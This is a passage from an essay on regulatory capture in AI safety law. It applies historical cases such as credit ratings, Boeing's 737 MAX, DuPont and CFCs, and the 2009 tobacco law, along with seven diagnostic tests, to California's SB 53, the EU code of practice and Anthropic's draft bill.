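Two differences make the reform harder to copy in AI. Engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney and measure the smoke again, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring danger. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most, and random assignment alone might achieve much less.

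### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show how repeat business can influence a judgement. The issuer of a bond normally chooses the agency and pays for the rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that had received the top rating that year.

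Those downgrades do not prove that the fees caused the mistakes, since many people who received no fees also misjudged the housing market. An earlier change in who paid for ratings provides a cleaner test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not charge corporate bond issuers until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

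The closest match to a rating agency in AI is a commercial evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again. METR's payment arrangement is different, but it depends on Anthropic for continued access much as a rating agency depends on the issuer for its next fee. The danger will grow if more evaluators enter the market, because companies will have more to choose from. More evaluators would help with the shortage, but only if someone other than the developer assigns the work.

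### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Amodei's June proposal modeled AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff and the manufacturers know their designs best. Boeing, for example, pays and manages the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work across the company. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software added by Boeing repeatedly pushed their noses down.

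The House transportation committee found in its 2020 final report on the crashes that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure. Delegation made the FAA rely on Boeing to recognise that the software mattered and say so, though it did not cause the faulty design.

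The closest match is the testing that AI companies do on their own models under laws such as SB 53. Anthropic's evaluators know its models better than any Californian official does, but Anthropic also pays their salaries and decides their promotions. An embedded evaluator from METR is more independent because METR makes those decisions, though that independence weakens once the evaluator starts discussing a job with Anthropic.

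## How to tell capture from genuine agreement about risk

A company's support for a safety rule is consistent with capture and also with an honest fear of what its product could do. Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof for anyone who alleges capture:

1. State what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
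3. Show that the industry acted, that it intended the move, and that its efforts could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

Most arguments about AI rules don't define the public interest. R Street judges a law mainly by its effect on competition and Kokotajlo by whether it prevents a catastrophe, so they could agree on every fact about SB 53 and still disagree about whether it served the public. Engstrom (2013) warns that people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest. The best protection is to make a claim specific enough to dispute, such as that officials should hear about stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, rather than an indisputable one like "AI should be safe."

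Showing that a company gained from a rule is not enough to show capture. Every rule shifts money between people, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a bitter argument between a father and son just before the father's murder. The argument would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, comes closest to meeting their standard. Even in that case, they find it hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

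An older case shows what genuine agreement can look like. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and historians commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this explanation. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners, who wanted to keep costs low and the quality of existing broadcasts high. The stations benefited from the decision but had no need to capture the commission to get it.

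### When a captured rule is still worth having

Moss and Carpenter separate weak from strong capture with a simple sum:

net benefit = B − K − C,

where B is the rule's benefit to the public, K is its cost and C is what the public loses through capture. Suppose a safety law would bring benefits of 10 at a cost of 4. If lobbying removes a duty worth 2, the public still gains 4 and the capture is weak. If lobbying costs the public 7, the result is −1, and no rule would be better. That is strong capture. (Moss and Carpenter also allow for a cut-off above zero.)

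So we can't decide what to do from the size of C alone. Carpenter and Moss accept that a rule written entirely to suit an industry could be only weakly captured if the public still benefits from it. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and ProMarket argues that capture alone seldom justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

A federal law that pre-empts state laws should be compared with those laws, because they would remain without it. If the state laws would give the public a net benefit of 5 and the federal law would give it 4, the federal law leaves people worse off, even though it is better than having no rules.

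### How little an endorsement proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of capture:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under capture ÷ probability of the evidence under sincere concern).

Suppose a company would endorse a certain rule with probability 0.9 if it were seeking capture and 0.8 if it were sincerely worried. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that it is seeking capture by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who thought the chance was 50 percent should raise it to about 53 percent, and someone who thought it was 10 percent should raise it to about 11 percent. An accusation from a rival is usually equally weak evidence, because the rival would probably make it whether or not it was true.

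A company's behaviour is more informative when capture and genuine agreement would lead it to act differently. Suppose legislators add an expensive duty to a bill, and a company would keep supporting the bill with probability 0.2 if it had wanted a weak rule and 0.7 if it was sincere. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the company wanted a weak rule should lower that to about 22 percent if the company keeps its support, and raise it to about 73 percent if it withdraws.

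These numbers are only illustrations, and multiplying many such ratios together as if they were independent would be a mistake. A company that has settled on a strategy will endorse several similar bills, so its second endorsement adds little evidence to the first. A company can also be both worried about risk and self-interested. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) lists coinciding public and industry interests as one reason a policy might match an industry's wishes without capture.

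### Seven tests

Evidence about a rule's content and history is more useful than guesses about what executives believe.

| Test | Entry-barrier capture predicts | Corrosive capture predicts | Sincere agreement predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New burden on the proposer | A real cost, but a heavier one for rivals | Little beyond what the company already does | New costs, if current practice falls short |
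| Exemption of small firms | Narrow or none | No clear pattern, since the aim is to lighten the company's own duties | An exemption for firms that pose little danger |
| Support that survives strengthening amendments | Yes, if rivals suffer more | No, or support comes only after legislators weaken the bill | Yes, unless the amendment is badly designed |
| Control of the tester | Testing that newcomers struggle to obtain | The company chooses, pays and can dismiss the tester | Someone else can choose the tester |
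| Evidence of the risk from people without a stake | Outsiders think the company exaggerates | Outsiders think the rule does too little about the danger | Outsiders describe much the same danger |
| The rule that would otherwise have passed | None, or one that burdened rivals less | A stricter one | A similar or weaker one |
| Power to tighten the rule later | Welcome if it would reach more challengers | Missing, or blocked by pre-emption | Present, with protection against abuse |

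Each test can mislead. A rule that costs a company little isn't necessarily a sham, because a company that fears a danger may already have taken precautions. Supporting a costly rule doesn't prove that a company is sincere either. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he presumed that they valued the expense as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could have stopped asking because of inertia or broad public support for the limits.

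A company might support an exemption for start-ups because its real competitors are larger, and the rule could still heavily burden a mid-sized challenger. Refusing an exemption isn't proof of a barrier to competition, because someone who fears biological weapons has good reason to want the rule to cover even a tiny company whose model could help make one.

Amendments described as "strengthening" may be unworkable, in which case a sincere company would oppose them. A company can also easily support a strict bill that has no chance of passing. The most revealing evidence is what a company asks for privately when the bill might become law.

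Companies have honest reasons to keep some control over testing, including trade secrets, the shortage of qualified evaluators, and the risk that a government tester might serve a hostile administration. The test for capture is whether a company keeps more control than those reasons require, such as a veto over an evaluator's conclusions.

Independent evidence of a danger shows that some rule could help, but not that the proposed rule is a good one. Outside researchers may not be fully independent, since they often depend on companies for data and money. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the economist Luigi Zingales on whether special interests can capture academic economists too.

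Nobody can observe the law that would have passed without industry's influence, although participants sometimes give hints. The chemical company DuPont helped officials draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, later said the result was "a lot better than it would have been" if industry had simply fought. His candid remark is evidence that industry influenced the law, but the law still made companies pay to test new chemicals.

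Officials may never use a power to tighten a rule, or they may use it to punish a company they dislike. A company that opposes such a power might fear this abuse, so it matters whether the company would accept the power with safeguards.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from dangerous ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

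DuPont mostly resisted regulation for the next 12 years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked officials to wait two or three years for better science and warned about the economic cost of restrictions. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1980 it helped organise a trade association to fight wider limits. When official estimates of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, it stopped funding its research on substitutes.

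The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. It also had commercial reasons. The price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and fewer companies could make them. Customers would not pay those prices unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected stricter American rules if it did nothing.

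An observer applying the seven tests to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 might have suspected both kinds of capture. Its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals would favour large chemical companies over small producers, especially those in developing countries. DuPont also preferred a compromise treaty to a faster phase-out in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to eliminate the chemicals within about ten years, but the Protocol, which governments signed that September, required only a 50 percent cut by 2000.

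Governments later strengthened the treaty. New measurements soon linked chlorine to the ozone hole and showed ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Some of the new rules went against DuPont's interests. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and, despite DuPont's objections, provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute then in production.

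DuPont said that it had followed the science, but Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of its strategy found that the company put shareholders first. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol needed political pressure and scientific evidence as well as economic incentives. DuPont's profit motive does not make the treaty a case of capture, because the treaty moved policy towards the company's interest without moving it away from the public's. The company's earlier campaign for delay is a better candidate for corrosive capture, although falling estimates of ozone loss also gave officials a reason to wait.

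### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In June 2009 Congress passed a bill giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the bill. The company sold 50.4 percent of US cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Its chief rivals opposed the bill and said that limits on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share, according to AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*.

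Researchers know a lot about Philip Morris's motives because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents. McDaniel and Malone searched these documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and found that the company supported regulation as part of an effort to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company's market research found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 2005).

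*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) sets out what each side got. The FDA gained power to reduce nicotine, restrict marketing and require large graphic warnings, and states regained the power to regulate tobacco advertising. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and states could not set stricter standards for the product itself. The law's ban on flavourings left out menthol. A doctor interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke* said menthol was left out because Philip Morris objected that it would lose 28 percent of its sales, though one guest's account is weak evidence.

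The FDA has struggled to use even the powers it clearly has. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts how cigarette companies challenged the first graphic warnings in court and won in 2012. The agency issued new ones in 2020, and litigation was still delaying them in December 2022.

Health groups that backed the law believed that compromise was the only way to get it. Glantz and colleagues reply that negotiators had settled the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that supporters could have asked for more after the 2008 election. If they are right, the law is a plausible case of weak capture, because it was worse than what Congress might have passed but probably better than nothing. They also cite a precedent from 1965, when the industry accepted warning labels in a law that kept states and cities from restricting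 cigarette advertising for the next 44 years.

DuPont and Philip Morris both expected to profit from regulation that would hurt some of their rivals, and both eventually faced overwhelming evidence that their products were dangerous, so neither motive nor evidence of risk distinguishes the two cases. The clearest difference is that governments could later ban CFCs, while the FDA cannot ban cigarettes. Two cases can't show how reliable the tests are in general, but they are a reason to give extra weight to whether officials have the power to tighten a rule.

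DuPont also had a substitute product to sell, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for frontier models. Like Philip Morris, they therefore have a strong reason to prefer rules that keep their main product on the market.

Internal documents can be much stronger evidence of intent than public statements. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to prevent binding rules. No comparable document from an AI company has become public, so nobody can say whether the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord had the same purpose.

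### The tests applied to three AI rules

| Test | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New burden on the proposer | Small for Anthropic, its main corporate supporter. Missing: a published cost estimate | Larger than California's. Missing: the cost to each company | Small for Anthropic. Missing: a cost estimate |
| Exemption of small firms | Yes, from the main duties | None based on revenue | Missing: the draft's definition of a covered company |
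| Support that survives strengthening amendments | Untested, because legislators weakened the bill before Anthropic endorsed it | Mixed: most large developers signed, but Meta refused | Anthropic promised changes after criticism. Missing: its response to amendments in Congress |
| Control of the tester | The company | The company, with review by the AI Office | The company can hire evaluators, which certify themselves |
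| Evidence of the risk from people without a stake | The governor's expert group took the risk seriously | The independent chairs made four severe risks compulsory | Outside investigators documented attacks by AI agents |
| The rule that would otherwise have passed | Possibly one with audits. Missing: who asked for their removal | The AI Act would still have applied. Missing: how far company workshops changed the code | Existing state laws would have remained. Missing: whether Congress would pass the stronger FRONTIER Act |
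| Power to tighten the rule later | The legislature can act, but no agency sets the safety standard | The AI Office can challenge a company's criteria | Only Congress could add safety standards, and states would lose power over several subjects |

SB 53's exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out start-ups. The bill's light duties and company-controlled testing are consistent with corrosive capture, but a company sincerely concerned about risk might also have accepted them as what could pass after a veto. The records of Senator Wiener's contacts with the industry might show which explanation is right. Carpenter and Moss also caution that weakening by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than weakening by an agency, because voters can remove the legislators.

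The EU code has no revenue exemption because it follows the AI Act, which OpenAI and Mistral had both lobbied to weaken. So although the lack of an exemption looks like a barrier to entry, the companies did not choose it.

Of the three, Anthropic's draft bill does worst on the power to tighten the rules. It is also the only one that a company wrote itself, so it is easy to show that Anthropic acted. But Carpenter's standard requires policy to have changed, and Congress has not passed the draft, so for now the text can only be evidence of what the company wanted.

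### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

Legislators can protect a rule from capture without deciding whether a company is sincere. Officials should stay in contact with industry, since Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" can hide the benefits of regulators and companies working together. But they should depend less on that contact, and it should be easier for others to see.

Publicly funded expertise would reduce regulators' dependence on industry. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government and civil society, with public computing infrastructure and research money that doesn't come from industry. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields, even regulators who pursue the public interest may end up favouring an industry because they need its information. McCarty suggests giving specialists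 careers that don't depend on the companies they regulate. Governments would probably have to pay AI researchers far more than they pay most officials.

Publishing draft bills would supply some of the evidence missing from the table. A legislature could require companies and advocacy groups to publish any bill text they give to lawmakers, and require sponsors to record who asked for each amendment. Anthropic promised to revise its draft within days of the leak, which suggests publicity can change a text while there is still time. Lobbyists could avoid the publication requirement by making requests in conversation, so sponsors' records would matter as much as the published drafts.

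Federal agencies already publish many proposed rules for comment. Wei and colleagues want people outside industry to have access earlier, when officials are still deciding which problems to address. Moss and Carpenter suggest appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies and giving consumers formal representatives. For AI, an agency could fund one advocate for people exposed to the risks and another for small developers, because a rule can fail either group.

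Assigning testers independently, as in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors, would stop a company from choosing who examines its models. It would also require strict rules on conflicts of interest. Under the 2009 tobacco law, a conflict disqualified someone from the scientific committee only if it fell within the previous 18 months.

Dividing power among several regulators can make capture harder, because a company has to win over all of them. But McCarty's work suggests that in technical fields, splitting scarce experts between agencies could leave each agency more dependent on industry. A better arrangement for AI might be a single well-staffed testing body that sends its findings to several authorities, including state attorneys general, each with the power to act.

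Courts can overturn a captured decision only after officials have made it, and only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. They are less useful against an agency that does nothing. Moss and Carpenter cite a proposal to have the White House office that reviews federal regulations also examine agencies' failures to act. A safety law could go further and require an agency to publish, on a regular schedule, what incidents and tests have shown, and let it raise or lower thresholds.

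General liability law also offers some protection against capture, because AI companies had no part in writing it. Dickinson would rely mainly on such law and avoid technology-specific statutes. Courts usually award damages only after someone has suffered harm, so liability is a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe. But legislators can keep liability alongside a safety law by not letting compliance shield a company from lawsuits.
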